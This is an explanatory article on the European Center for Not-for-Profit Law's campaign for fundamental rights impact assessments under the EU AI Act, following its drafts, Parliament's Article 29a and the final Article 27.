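# The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's campaign for fundamental rights impact assessments in the EU AI Act

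## ECNL, the AI Act and the missing duty on those who use AI

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) is a civil-society organisation in The Hague that works on laws governing how people form associations, protest and take part in public life. From 2021 it campaigned for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, to require organisations to assess, before using a high-risk AI system, how that use could affect people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, contained no such duty. Article 27 of the Act now contains a version of it, but the EU has postponed its start to 2 December 2027.

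AI was a late addition to ECNL's work. According to EDRi's *Affiliate in the Spotlight* (2022), a profile that ECNL wrote for the European digital rights network it had joined the year before, the organisation began in Hungary, where it supported the first laws for civil-society groups in Central and Eastern Europe, and moved to The Hague in 2018. It came to AI partly through its work on protest and surveillance. Surveillance directly affects civic freedom, since people who expect a camera to identify them at a demonstration may decide not to go. ECNL's *Civic freedom protections in standards on AI and emerging technologies* describes how the organisation advised the UN human rights office on new technologies at peaceful protests. ECNL also represented international NGOs on the committee with which the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, was preparing its own rules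 on AI. In the EDRi profile, ECNL wrote that many civil-society groups stayed out of policy discussions because words like "artificial intelligence" intimidated them.

### A law about products

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, dated 21 April 2021, follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which is behind the CE mark on toys and machinery. The Commission based it mainly on the EU's power to keep the internal market working, and put most of the duties on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The draft called the organisation that uses the system under its authority the "user", and the final Act calls it the "deployer". If a supermarket chain buys software to rank its job applicants, the company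 that sells the software under its own name is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The applicants are neither, and the draft gave them no right of redress.

The Commission proposed stricter rules for some uses of AI than for others. It wanted to ban a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems could go on the market if they met a set of requirements. Chatbots, deepfakes and a few other systems would only have to be disclosed. No new obligations would apply to the remaining AI systems, which were the vast majority according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

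A system could count as high-risk in two ways. It could be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needed an outside inspection, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose could appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. The Commission could add uses later, but only within those areas.

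Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system met the Act's requirements. These covered the quality of the training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. They also included a risk management process, in which the provider identified foreseeable risks and reduced them to an acceptable level. The provider then signed a declaration and affixed the CE mark, and Annex III systems were entered in a public EU database. Providers carried out the assessment themselves in seven of the eight Annex III areas; an independent body might have to take part only for biometric systems. The Commission left the assessment largely to providers because the field was moving fast and the expertise to audit AI was only beginning to build up.

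Deployers had far fewer duties. They had to follow the provider's instructions, make sure that any input data they controlled suited the system's purpose, monitor the system, suspend it and report if they saw a risk, and keep the logs. If data protection law already required them to assess risks, they had to use the provider's information to do so. Beyond that existing duty, nothing required the supermarket chain to assess how the software would affect applicants before using it.

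### What a provider cannot know

The Commission took some account of context. A system's "intended purpose" included the conditions of use that the provider specified, the provider had to consider foreseeable misuse, and a deployer who changed the purpose took over the provider's duties. But these rules depended on the context the provider imagined in advance. A deployer could follow the stated purpose exactly and still use the system in a place, or on a group of people, that the provider had never considered.

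Hungary offered an example four years later, in March 2025, when its parliament rushed through amendments that banned Pride events and widened the use of facial recognition at such gatherings. ECNL's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) recounts that observers spotted facial recognition vans at the Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs that year, and that the authorities opened criminal proceedings against the organisers. An estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people still marched in Budapest, but ECNL worries about those who stay at home because they expect to be scanned and punished.

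A conscientious provider of face-matching software could have measured error rates, compared them across skin colours, tested the logs and written a careful manual for its conformity assessment, and everything might have been in order. But the danger came from a new statute and the choice of crowd, and a more accurate system would have made it worse. The police knew the statute, the date and the route, none of which the provider could have known during that assessment.

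The Hungarian case is an imperfect example. ECNL and its partners argue that the Hungarian law probably breaches the Act's outright ban on live biometric identification, and if they are right, no assessment could make the practice lawful. A police force determined to scan a march also might not assess the consequences honestly. Even so, some harms become visible only to whoever decides where and on whom to use a system, and the 2021 draft did not require that party to look for them.

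### Two older assessments and a new one

Two existing kinds of assessment could have filled the gap. One is the human rights impact assessment (HRIA), which Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, describes as a process for identifying and addressing the harm a project may do to people's enjoyment of their human rights. It is rooted in the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for the harm their activities do to people. Some of the best-known HRIAs concern mines, such as a 2014 assessment of the Bisha mine in Eritrea. An HRIA can cover any human right, and good practice requires the assessors to talk to the people affected.

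The HRIA has no legal force because the Guiding Principles do not bind companies. It also lacks a settled method for AI. Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, warns that an HRIA of an AI system differs from the traditional kind and that there is little experience with it. One likely reason is that an assessor can visit a mine and its neighbours, while recruitment software affects thousands of people who may never learn that it sorted them.

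The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) from any organisation whose processing of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. That organisation, which the GDPR calls the controller, will often be the one the AI Act calls the deployer. The phrase "rights and freedoms" is broad, so on paper the DPIA covers more than privacy.

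Access Now (2020), an international digital rights organisation, explained why this was not enough. The controller decides for itself whether the risk is high, and so whether it needs a DPIA, which Access Now called a significant loophole. A law about personal data also does little to regulate systems that use other data, or to protect groups from harm. Access Now gave the example of over-policing. A program that sends patrols to districts based on past burglary counts might process no personal data and still change daily life for everyone who lives there.

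A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a written study, made before an AI system goes into use, of how that use may affect people's fundamental rights. In the EU, these are chiefly the rights in its Charter, from privacy and non-discrimination to free assembly and a fair trial. The FRIA takes its breadth from the HRIA and its legal obligation from the DPIA. Mantelero traces the FRIA to both and says the Parliament won it against a Commission proposal that referred to fundamental rights without protecting them adequately.

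### The position paper of July 2021

In June 2020, before there was a draft law, ECNL (2020) called for human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) throughout the development and use of AI systems. It was responding to the Commission's public consultation on its White Paper, an early outline of its plans for AI. Access Now, in its own reply that month, wanted whoever develops or deploys a system to prove through an HRIA that it does not violate human rights. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, asked for mandatory "fundamental rights impact assessments", the term eventually adopted, for all AI applications.

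The 2021 proposal gave ECNL a more definite target. On 23 July, Wisniak (2021) objected in *ECNL Position Statement on the EU AI Act* that the obligations fell almost entirely on providers, although the users of AI systems are "best positioned to understand the context in which the systems are deployed". ECNL therefore wanted users to carry out human rights due diligence, including HRIAs, before deploying a system and continuously afterwards. Continuing after deployment matters because a change in the population or the law can alter a system's effects even if the software stays the same.

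Wisniak thought conformity assessment could not replace a fundamental rights impact assessment. The provider mostly assesses itself and has an interest in passing. It also writes the statement of purpose that the risk category depends on, so it has an incentive to make the system sound less risky. The technical standards it checks against come from bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, the European standardisation organisations, where affected communities have hardly any presence. Wisniak also doubted that cleaner data would remove discrimination, because the way an institution uses a system can deepen existing inequality even when the data is good.

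Instead of a purely technical check, Wisniak proposed an assessment that begins with three questions, in an order familiar to human rights lawyers: whether the technology's purpose is legitimate, whether the technology achieves it, and whether it is proportionate or something less intrusive could produce the same result. The assessment should begin "and where necessary end" with these questions, so a bad answer to the first makes the others unnecessary. For example, identifying people who attended a peaceful march in order to punish them is not a legitimate purpose, so the assessment would end before considering the accuracy of the cameras. A conformity assessment would still consider their accuracy, because the provider has already fixed the purpose.

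ECNL also wanted deployers to consult the people they would use a system on, especially marginalised groups, and the market surveillance authority, the national body that would enforce the Act. It argued that consultation was as much a matter of knowledge as of fairness, since these groups understand risks on the ground that an engineer or compliance officer may miss. Wisniak added that participation costs money and asked for public resources to support it.

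The paper's demand on deployers is unambiguous, but it is less clear how its other proposals fit together. In one passage Wisniak advocates HRIAs instead of conformity assessments. Elsewhere the paper proposes reforming the conformity assessment, with outside audits, published results and a new check whenever a system enters a new geographic, social or political setting, and it includes the three questions in that reform. ECNL also wanted an HRIA as the starting point for regulating every AI system, high-risk or not, which goes far beyond the final Act.

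Wisniak's best argument, that a provider cannot judge its own product impartially, can also be turned on deployers, since a deployer that has already paid for the product is hardly a neutral judge of its use. Consultation and publicity are partial answers, but the paper contains no account of who would check a deployer's HRIA or what would follow from a poor one. The evidence that HRIAs work is also thin. Wisniak pointed to a Council of Europe consultation in which respondents preferred them to other ways of governing AI, but that only shows support among those who replied, and the paper has no example of an HRIA that changed or stopped an AI system. The case for the duty rested mainly on the reasoning about context, which seems sound.

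In November 2021 ECNL joined about 120 organisations in a common statement on the Act. ECNL's *Calling for an EU AI Act that puts fundamental rights first* (2021) lists the statement's drafters, who included EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch but not ECNL. CADE's *Civil society groups urge EU to prioritise fundamental rights in AI regulation* reports that the statement asked, among other things, for an obligation on users of high-risk AI to conduct HRIAs. The demand therefore had the support of a broad coalition by the end of the year, but none of these papers had yet drafted it as an article of law, with a list of contents and a deadline. ECNL turned to that in 2022.

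### From proposal to law

Such a text could enter the Act only at certain points. In the EU's ordinary procedure, only the Commission can make the formal proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, then each work out a position on it. In the Parliament, committees examine the proposal, members table amendments and the full house votes. Outside organisations usually have their best chance in the Parliament, because any member can take up wording that a campaigner has drafted. Governments negotiate the Council's position among themselves, and those negotiations are harder to follow from outside.

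Neither the Parliament nor the Council can impose its version of a law. Their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed talks, known as trilogues, to negotiate a single text, which the Parliament and the Council must then both approve. A duty that appears only in the Parliament's position becomes law if the Council accepts it in these talks, often in a reduced form and in exchange for something else.

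## The assessment ECNL drafted and the version Parliament adopted

ECNL published its draft on 4 April 2022 as its third set of proposed amendments to the Act. It wrote in its announcement, *EU AI Act must have a standardised methodology for impact assessments* (2022), that the draft drew on its own research and on proposals from CAHAI, the Council of Europe's committee on AI.

The full paper, ECNL's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, begins by criticizing the rules for updating Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The Commission could not add new areas to the list, would review it only once a year, and would not have to consult anyone outside. ECNL wanted impact assessments to supply evidence about AI systems continuously. The planned European Artificial Intelligence Board, which would advise the Commission, could then request changes to the list, and the Commission would have eight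 weeks to consider each request. ECNL asked for assessments of every AI system, since a system might be missing from Annex III only because nobody had studied it yet.

### What users would have had to do

ECNL drafted two new articles that placed the duty on users, or deployers. Draft Article 28a would have required anyone about to put an AI system into use to first define the categories of people and groups it was likely to affect. Draft Article 28b would then have required them to assess the system's impact "in the context of use" against at least eight criteria.

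A supermarket chain that wanted to rank job applicants with software it had bought would state (a) the purpose of the system and (b) where and for how long it planned to use it. It would check (c) that the system was legal under EU and national law, including fundamental rights law, accessibility law and the AI Act. It would assess (d) the likely impact on fundamental rights, direct or indirect, and (e) any specific risk of harming marginalised people or deepening existing inequality. It would also consider (f) the effect on the environment, including energy consumption, and (g) any other harm to the public interest. It would then explain (h) how it planned to reduce the harms it had identified and how well it expected those steps to work.

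If the chain could not identify adequate steps, it could not use the software. This was the toughest clause in the draft, but the chain itself would decide which steps were adequate. ECNL did not propose that anyone approve the assessment in advance. Market surveillance authorities could consider it when they investigated a risky system, possibly years later.

During the assessment, the chain "should notify" national authorities and other interested bodies to get their input. ECNL named equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, data protection agencies and social partners (unions and employers' organisations). If the chain found a particular risk to one group, such as applicants with disabilities, it would also have to notify organisations representing that group before using the software. But it would not have to wait for a reply or explain why it had ignored one.

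If the chain went ahead, it would publish the results when it registered its use of the system. It would need a new assessment for each new deployment. ECNL did not define "deployment", so it is unclear whether opening a branch in another country would count. Where the GDPR already required a DPIA, the chain would do both assessments together and publish the fundamental rights assessment as an addendum.

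None of the draft's eight criteria directly addresses the three opening questions of ECNL's 2021 position paper, on legitimacy, effectiveness and proportionality. A lawyer would probably raise proportionality when checking compliance with fundamental rights law, but a personnel manager working through the list might not. Under the 2021 paper, an illegitimate purpose would also end the assessment, while the 2022 draft expressly ruled out using the system only if adequate mitigation was lacking.

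### Where the draft did not hold together

In the introduction to its paper, ECNL promised assessments that would vary with the level of risk. Providers and users of systems not classed as high-risk would complete a basic checklist, and would go further only if it pointed to a high risk. The Commission would adopt a standard method with a basic module for these systems and a detailed one for high-risk systems.

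ECNL did not write either module into the draft articles. The only clause on methodology, in Article 7, covers how the Commission decides whether to add a use to Annex III. Article 28b sets the same eight criteria for all users of all AI systems, so a village library with a spam filter would have to assess the filter's effect on marginalised people, consider its energy consumption and notify the equality body. One more paragraph in Article 28b could have fixed this. Without it, the draft was open to the complaint about needless paperwork that the basic module was supposed to answer.

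The duty on providers had a more serious flaw. Under draft Article 43(7), providers of high-risk systems would assess their impact as part of the conformity assessment, using all of ECNL's eight criteria except the place and duration of use, which a provider often cannot know. If the provider could not identify adequate mitigation, the notified body, an independent inspector, would refuse to issue a certificate. But most Annex III providers would carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without needing a certificate from a notified body. A company selling software to rank job applicants could therefore conclude that it had no adequate way to reduce the harm, publish that conclusion and still sell the product.

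ECNL could have solved this by forbidding the provider to sell the system, as it had forbidden users to use it. Its clause could also have worked if an independent third party had to assess the system. Alexandra Geese, a German Green member of the European Parliament (MEP), proposed this for all Annex III systems in June 2022, according to Parltrack, a website that records MEPs' work.

ECNL wanted the Board to consider the findings of providers' assessments when it advised on Annex III. Oddly, ECNL did not mention users' assessments there, although its case for the whole scheme rested on users' knowledge of context.

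### Whether it was feasible

ECNL expected objections about cost and answered them under the heading "Why this is doable". It noted that the standards bodies ISO and IEEE were already working on standards for impact and risk assessment. Facebook and Open Loop, a programme for trying out technology policy, had also tested an impact assessment framework with 10 EU-based AI start-ups. The pilot had led to recommendations for a clear legal basis and robust guidance.

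The pilot is some evidence that small companies can carry out an assessment. But AI start-ups mostly build AI, so they are more like the Act's providers than like a supermarket chain or a welfare office. The ten companies also agreed to take part, so the pilot doesn't show how a reluctant company would behave.

The Dutch example is closer to what ECNL wanted from users. The Dutch interior ministry had developed the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (IAMA), a human rights assessment for algorithms, which ECNL cited as a sign that governments were willing to impose such obligations. EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), a joint paper by nine organisations including ECNL, described the IAMA as a requirement on public authorities, which seems too strong. In a speech quoted in the same paper, the Dutch digitalisation minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, called it a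 "tool". Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022), another joint statement, cites a motion in which Dutch MPs asked for mandatory assessments, which they would hardly have needed to do if the IAMA had already been binding.

ECNL's best argument was probably that the new assessment would be a broader add-on to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which many users, especially public bodies, already had to carry out. This argument makes sense for software that ranks applicants, which cannot work without personal data. It is weaker for Access Now's example of a program that directs police patrols using burglary counts, because its user may never have done a DPIA and would have to start from scratch.

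ECNL gave no cost figures. It wrote that a basic assessment "should not incur onerous costs for providers" unless their system was in fact high-risk, but it had not drafted the basic assessment.

### Through the committees

Parliament's first draft report on the Act did not include an impact assessment. The internal market and civil liberties committees shared responsibility for the Act, and each had a rapporteur, a member who leads the work on a law. The two rapporteurs released the draft on 20 April 2022, sixteen days after ECNL's announcement. It proposed several new duties for users, such as telling people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. In a joint statement published by Fair Trials that May, civil-society groups called the assessment "crucial" and argued that the Act could not hold users to account without it.

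MEPs then tabled some 3,000 amendments, and the two committees debated them on 30 June. According to *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*, a report by the Brussels news service Agence Europe, much of the discussion concerned fundamental rights and high-risk systems. The centre-left Socialists and Democrats wanted an impact assessment before such systems went into use, and several other political groups agreed. "This is a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal," said Brando Benifei, the Italian Socialist who was rapporteur for the internal market committee. His own draft report had not included the requirement either. Members disagreed more over the definition of AI. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to exclude certain static algorithms, while others wanted the definition to be as broad as possible.

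By 11 January 2023 the rapporteurs were discussing a compromise text that included an assessment, as Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems, co-rapporteurs discuss inclusion of a fundamental rights impact* reports. That April, ECNL and its allies pressed Parliament further with a joint statement, Amnesty International's *Make sure the AI act protects peoples rights* (2023), which lists ECNL among its fourteen drafters. On 14 June the full Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). ECNL welcomed the result the same day in *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023).

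The assessment was now Article 29a. The table compares ECNL's draft with the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law.

| | ECNL's draft, April 2022 | Parliament's Article 29a, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Users of any AI system | Deployers of Annex III high-risk systems, except those for critical infrastructure |
| Contents | Affected people (Article 28a); purpose; place and duration; legality; impact on rights, including indirect impact; risks to marginalised groups and of greater inequality; environment; other harm to the public interest; mitigation and its likely effectiveness | Affected people; purpose; place and duration; compliance with fundamental rights law; reasonably foreseeable impact on rights; risks to marginalised or vulnerable groups; environment; detailed mitigation plan; governance, including human oversight, complaints and redress |
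| Duty to refrain from use | If the user cannot identify adequate mitigation | If the deployer cannot identify a detailed mitigation plan; it must then inform the provider and the national authority |
| New assessment | For each new deployment | Required for first use; deployer may reuse earlier work in similar cases, but must reassess if the criteria are no longer met |
| Consultation | User should notify authorities and stakeholders, and must notify representatives of a group at particular risk | Deployer must notify the authority and stakeholders, involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and allow six weeks for replies; voluntary for small and medium-sized firms |
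| Publication | Results, by every user that goes ahead | Summary, by public authorities and one specified class of companies |
| DPIA | Done together; new assessment published as an addendum | Done together; DPIA published as an addendum |

Parliament's biggest cut was to exclude every system outside Annex III, including the library's spam filter. Most private companies also no longer had to publish their assessments. A supermarket chain would still have to assess its recruitment software, but rejected applicants would have no right under Article 29a to read the assessment.

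A small change in wording weakened the duty to refrain from use. ECNL's draft required deployers not to use a system if they could not identify *adequate* mitigation, while Parliament's version applied this duty if they could not identify a *detailed plan*, which could still be ineffective. Parliament also dropped the requirement to estimate how effective the mitigation would be, and such an estimate might have revealed an ineffective plan. However, Parliament required deployers without a plan to report this to the authority, and it required the authority to take this into account when investigating, which ECNL's draft had left optional.

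ECNL had mostly asked deployers to notify people, but Parliament required large ones to involve representatives of those affected, though only "to best extent possible", and to give them time to respond. Parliament also added the governance system to the assessment, so a deployer would have to explain who oversaw the software and where a rejected applicant could complain.

The publication rules were inconsistent. Article 29a required deployers to publish the DPIA as an addendum to the new assessment, but most private companies did not have to publish that assessment. Article 29(6) required deployers to publish only a summary of the DPIA.

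### Whose text it was

Several of Parliament's criteria match ECNL's almost word for word. For example, both texts list "a clear outline of the intended geographic and temporal scope" of the system's use. Two drafters are unlikely to have written that phrase independently, but Parliament probably did not take it directly from ECNL's paper.

The nine organisations behind the joint paper also wrote EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, an undated and unfinished draft with nearly the same two articles, numbered 29a and 29b. The draft covers only Annex III high-risk systems and gives the bodies consulted six weeks to respond. Both features appear in Parliament's text but not in ECNL's own paper.

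MEPs from at least four political groups used this material in their June 2022 amendments. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of the Left, tabled the two joint articles almost unchanged, as Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows. The Dutch liberal Sophia in 't Veld proposed a "human rights impact assessment" in a single paragraph that closely follows the summary in the EDRi paper, according to Parltrack's *97 Amendments of Sophia IN 'T VELD related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Geese wrote a longer version for the Greens and added the question of whether the use was proportionate and necessary, which ECNL had left out and Parliament did not keep.

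The version closest to Article 29a came from Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese Socialist, and it shows signs of editing. In her amendment, which Parltrack reproduces, the categories of affected people are point (ba), between (b) and (c). The lettering suggests that someone inserted the point into an existing list, and its wording is that of the organisations' separate article on affected people. The organisations had also written that "users" of "systems" must assess "the systems' impact". Leitão-Marques changed the start of the sentence to the singular "a high-risk AI system" but left the apostrophe after the "s", and the error remained in the text that Parliament adopted a year later.

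Parliament's list also jumps from (h) to (j). Point (j), on the governance system, repeats the wording of point (j) in Geese's amendment, as Parltrack records it. Most likely, the negotiators started from Leitão-Marques's text and pasted in Geese's last point without changing its letter.

The wording therefore links Parliament's text to the nine organisations about as clearly as wording alone can. Agence Europe's report of the June debate includes no remark from an MEP about the text's origin, but the apostrophe is hard to explain unless the text came from those organisations.

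ECNL's own share is harder to establish. The joint EDRi paper's filename includes the date 17 February 2022, before ECNL's announcement, but the paper quotes van Huffelen's speech of 30 March, so somebody revised it later. Either text could have come first. A footnote in ECNL's paper refers to an AlgorithmWatch amendment on registering high-risk systems as "quoted below", but the paper does not then quote it. ECNL may have copied the passage from a longer shared document and widened it to all AI systems by removing the words "high-risk". That would also explain why Article 28b has no lighter check for ordinary systems.

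One other match points more directly to ECNL as the source. Leitão-Marques proposed, in the same words as ECNL's amendment to Article 84, that the Commission consult people affected by AI, academics and civil society when it reviewed the Act. The wording could still have come from a common source, since the coalition shared its drafting. Konečná's amendment to another article, on transparency, repeats several of the changes ECNL had proposed to the criteria for high-risk systems.

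The evidence supports calling ECNL a co-author, with eight other organisations, of the joint draft behind Article 29a. Unlike the joint draft, ECNL's own paper proposed a duty on users of every AI system, a matching assessment by providers and a method with two modules. Parliament included none of these proposals in Article 29a.

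## The 2023 negotiations and what Article 27 requires

The trilogues began on 14 June 2023, immediately after Parliament's vote. The Council's position, which national governments had settled the previous December, contained no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Spain took over the Council's rotating presidency on 1 July and, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*, began asking the other governments how far they would move from that position.

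The Spanish Presidency raised Parliament's proposed fundamental rights impact assessment with member states in a note of 10 July, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023). It was willing to accept an assessment "for the sake of reaching a comprehensive compromise", but only for public-sector deployers and only on matters that other laws did not already cover, such as the GDPR with its data protection impact assessment. Deployers would check that the provider had met its duties, then assess any risks the provider had not reduced. Parliament's six-week consultation would become voluntary or be dropped.

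These terms would have exempted the supermarket chain. They also conflict with the duty's purpose, because a public body that starts from the provider's list of risks is less likely to notice one the provider overlooked.

### The campaign during the talks

On 12 July ECNL announced a joint appeal by 150 organisations, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, of which ECNL was one of 13 drafters. The signatories wanted every public and private deployer to conduct and publish a FRIA before each deployment of a high-risk system, and to involve civil society and affected people. The joint text mentions only deployers, but ECNL's own notice, *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people's rights* (2023), described the demand as an obligation on "developers and deployers", so ECNL had apparently not given up on the provider's assessment from its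 2022 draft.

A group of academics followed on 12 September with an appeal that Gianclaudio Malgieri, Alessandro Mantelero and Vincenzo Tiani launched through the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre. According to the announcement Tafani circulated in *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment*, they asked for clear criteria, public summaries of the results, participation by affected people, and a role for independent public authorities. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that more than 150 professors had signed by 27 September. The announcement does not mention ECNL, but it shows that Mantelero, who later wrote about the origins of the FRIA, had also campaigned for it.

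ECNL's role is clearest in the letter of 28 September, Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, which ECNL drafted and coordinated with Liberties and the European Civic Forum. More than 60 organisations signed it, and the organisers sent it to EU legislators, according to European Civic Forum's *The AI Act must protect the Rule of Law* (2023). The signatories pointed out that the Digital Services Act already required very large online platforms to assess their risks. They wanted public authorities, including the police, to conduct FRIAs, and the people affected to be able to comment on the findings.

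They also warned about a change to Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. Both Parliament and the Council wanted to let providers decide that a system on the Annex III list was not high-risk. If a provider did so, the high-risk duties would no longer apply to the provider or the deployer, so a public authority could use the system without a FRIA.

On 23 October, the day before the fourth trilogue, ECNL and eleven other organisations wrote to Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache. The letter, *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (Amnesty International, 2023), is mostly about policing, migration and national security. It mentions the FRIA in one sentence, as an achievement that the negotiators should not let others dilute. The letter does not show whether the negotiators replied, or whether ECNL also met them or sent them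 suggested wording.

Like ECNL's coalition, Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, asked legislators in November to keep the private sector in scope. Avaaz asked for the same in an open letter, *Human rights in the AI Act*, and claimed the support of nearly 240,000 Europeans.

### Whether the DPIA was enough

Opponents of the FRIA argued that existing law, or other parts of the Act, already served its purpose. In August, Lawrence-Archer (2023) answered this objection in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, a legal opinion from the data rights firm AWO.

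Lawrence-Archer used a hypothetical border agency to show that a law about personal data leaves gaps. The agency uses data on the routes of intercepted boats to predict where unseaworthy ones will appear, and sends its patrols there. If it tolerates too many missed boats, people may drown, but it would not need a data protection impact assessment because it has no data about individuals.

The two laws also define high risk differently. Software that schedules job interviews would count as high-risk under the draft Act because its purpose is recruitment, but setting appointment times would probably not require a DPIA. The example also supports the other side, since it is not obvious why scheduling software should need a fundamental rights assessment.

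Even where the GDPR requires a DPIA, official guidance steers organisations towards data security. The French regulator's guidance describes a bribed employee and hijacked emails, and the Irish regulator's examples include improper disclosure of data but not discrimination by an algorithm. Lawrence-Archer conceded that this could not prove DPIAs neglect other rights, because organisations rarely publish their DPIAs.

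The opinion also said that a provider's risk management cannot cover every use of its program. A program that predicts people's problem-solving skill, for example, could set the starting level in an online game or sort applicants for government jobs. The opinion added that authorities receive incident reports only after the harm has occurred. Where a FRIA and a DPIA did overlap, Lawrence-Archer thought the deployer could do them together, as Parliament had proposed.

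This is a good answer to the complaint about duplication. But AWO was asked only about duplication, so the opinion doesn't address what a FRIA would cost or whether deployers would have the skill to do one. Both worries seem reasonable. A local council may know its residents well but have no staff who understand the software well enough to follow the provider's documentation.

### The "light version"

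The second trilogue, on 18 July, had the FRIA on its agenda but did not settle it. On 24 November, in the Council of the European Union's second *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), the Presidency told governments that some form of FRIA was "absolutely necessary" for an overall agreement with Parliament and asked them to accept a "light version". The terms were mostly those of July, but private companies providing services of general interest would now have to do the assessment too. Deployers would send their results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form instead of consulting anyone.

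The Presidency also described the FRIA as closely linked to the disputes over banned practices and exceptions for the police, where it wanted to keep almost everything the governments had asked for. This suggests that the Council accepted the FRIA partly as a concession in a larger trade.

The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. European Sources Online records that Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and that the Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July. The final article is close to the Presidency's light version. The main difference is that it also covers credit scoring and some insurance, which the Presidency had not mentioned when describing its proposal. The negotiators also left out the idea that deployers need only consider risks the provider had failed to reduce.

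### Article 27 as adopted

The official text, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 27*, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires certain users of high-risk AI systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before deploying them. It applies to the systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The duty falls on public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

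Suppose a state university wants to use software to rank its applicants. It would have to describe (a) the admissions process in which it will use the software, in line with the software's intended purpose, and (b) how long and how often it will use it. It would identify (c) the people and groups likely to be affected in that specific context and (d) the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information. It would also describe (e) how staff will oversee the software, following the provider's instructions, and (f) what it will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible internally and how applicants can complain.

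Most of this is description, but (d) calls for analysis. There the university might notice, for example, that the software undervalues foreign school certificates or marks down applicants who interrupted their studies because of illness.

Under paragraph 2, the duty applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, the university may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. The article does not define "similar", so a university that has assessed the software for its law school might decide that the medical school needs no separate assessment. Relying on the provider's assessment also raises ECNL's 2021 objection that the provider does not know the context. If the university later considers that something in the assessment has changed, it must update the information, whereas Parliament had wanted a new assessment.

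Paragraph 3 requires the university to notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit a completed template. The university does not have to wait for approval. For exceptional reasons such as public security, authorities can allow a system onto the market without the usual conformity assessment. In those cases the deployer may be exempt from notifying them, but it must still do the FRIA.

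Under paragraph 4, if a DPIA already meets some of these obligations, the FRIA complements it. Paragraph 5 requires the AI Office to develop the template. A 2026 amendment has since changed both paragraphs.

### Three deployers

Article 27 clearly covers a state university's use of AI in admissions, because the university is a public body and Annex III includes university admissions. A private university is probably covered too, because Recital 96, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists education among the areas where private entities may provide public services, along with healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. The boundary is still vague. A non-profit housing association seems to qualify, but an ordinary landlord might not.

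Article 27 does not require a private employer like the supermarket chain, which sells groceries, to do a FRIA when it screens CVs. The screening software is high-risk, so the chain still has a deployer's general duties and must tell applicants that it is using the system. A city council that bought the same software to screen the same people's CVs would have to do the assessment.

Even a privately owned bank must assess a system it uses to score loan applicants, because paragraph 1 specifically includes that use. It would probably not have to assess its recruitment software. The law therefore gives a rejected borrower more protection than a rejected job applicant, for no obvious reason. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, a civil-society update published during the talks, argued that risks to fundamental rights are no less severe when a private company causes them, and gave the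 workplace as its example.

All three results apply only if the system is high-risk. The Act kept a narrower version of the exemption that ECNL and its partners had warned about in September. A provider can still document its view that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, and the deployer then does not have to carry out the FRIA. The provider cannot do this if the system profiles people, as software that ranks students, jobseekers or borrowers usually does.

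### The limits

Article 27 omits Parliament's ban on using a system without a plan to reduce the harm. The change in item (f) may matter as much. Parliament's plan was meant to reduce harm, while the adopted text requires measures for when something has gone wrong ("in the case of the materialisation of those risks"). The university could identify a serious risk to disabled applicants, describe its complaints procedure and start using the software the next day.

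The negotiators also removed the study of environmental effects, the express check that the use complies with fundamental rights law, and the specific reference to marginalised groups. A deployer can still consider these groups under points (c) and (d), but it has to identify them without a prompt from the text.

Consultation remains only in Recital 96, which states that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected people, independent experts and civil society. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty, and "could" would make consultation optional even in a binding article.

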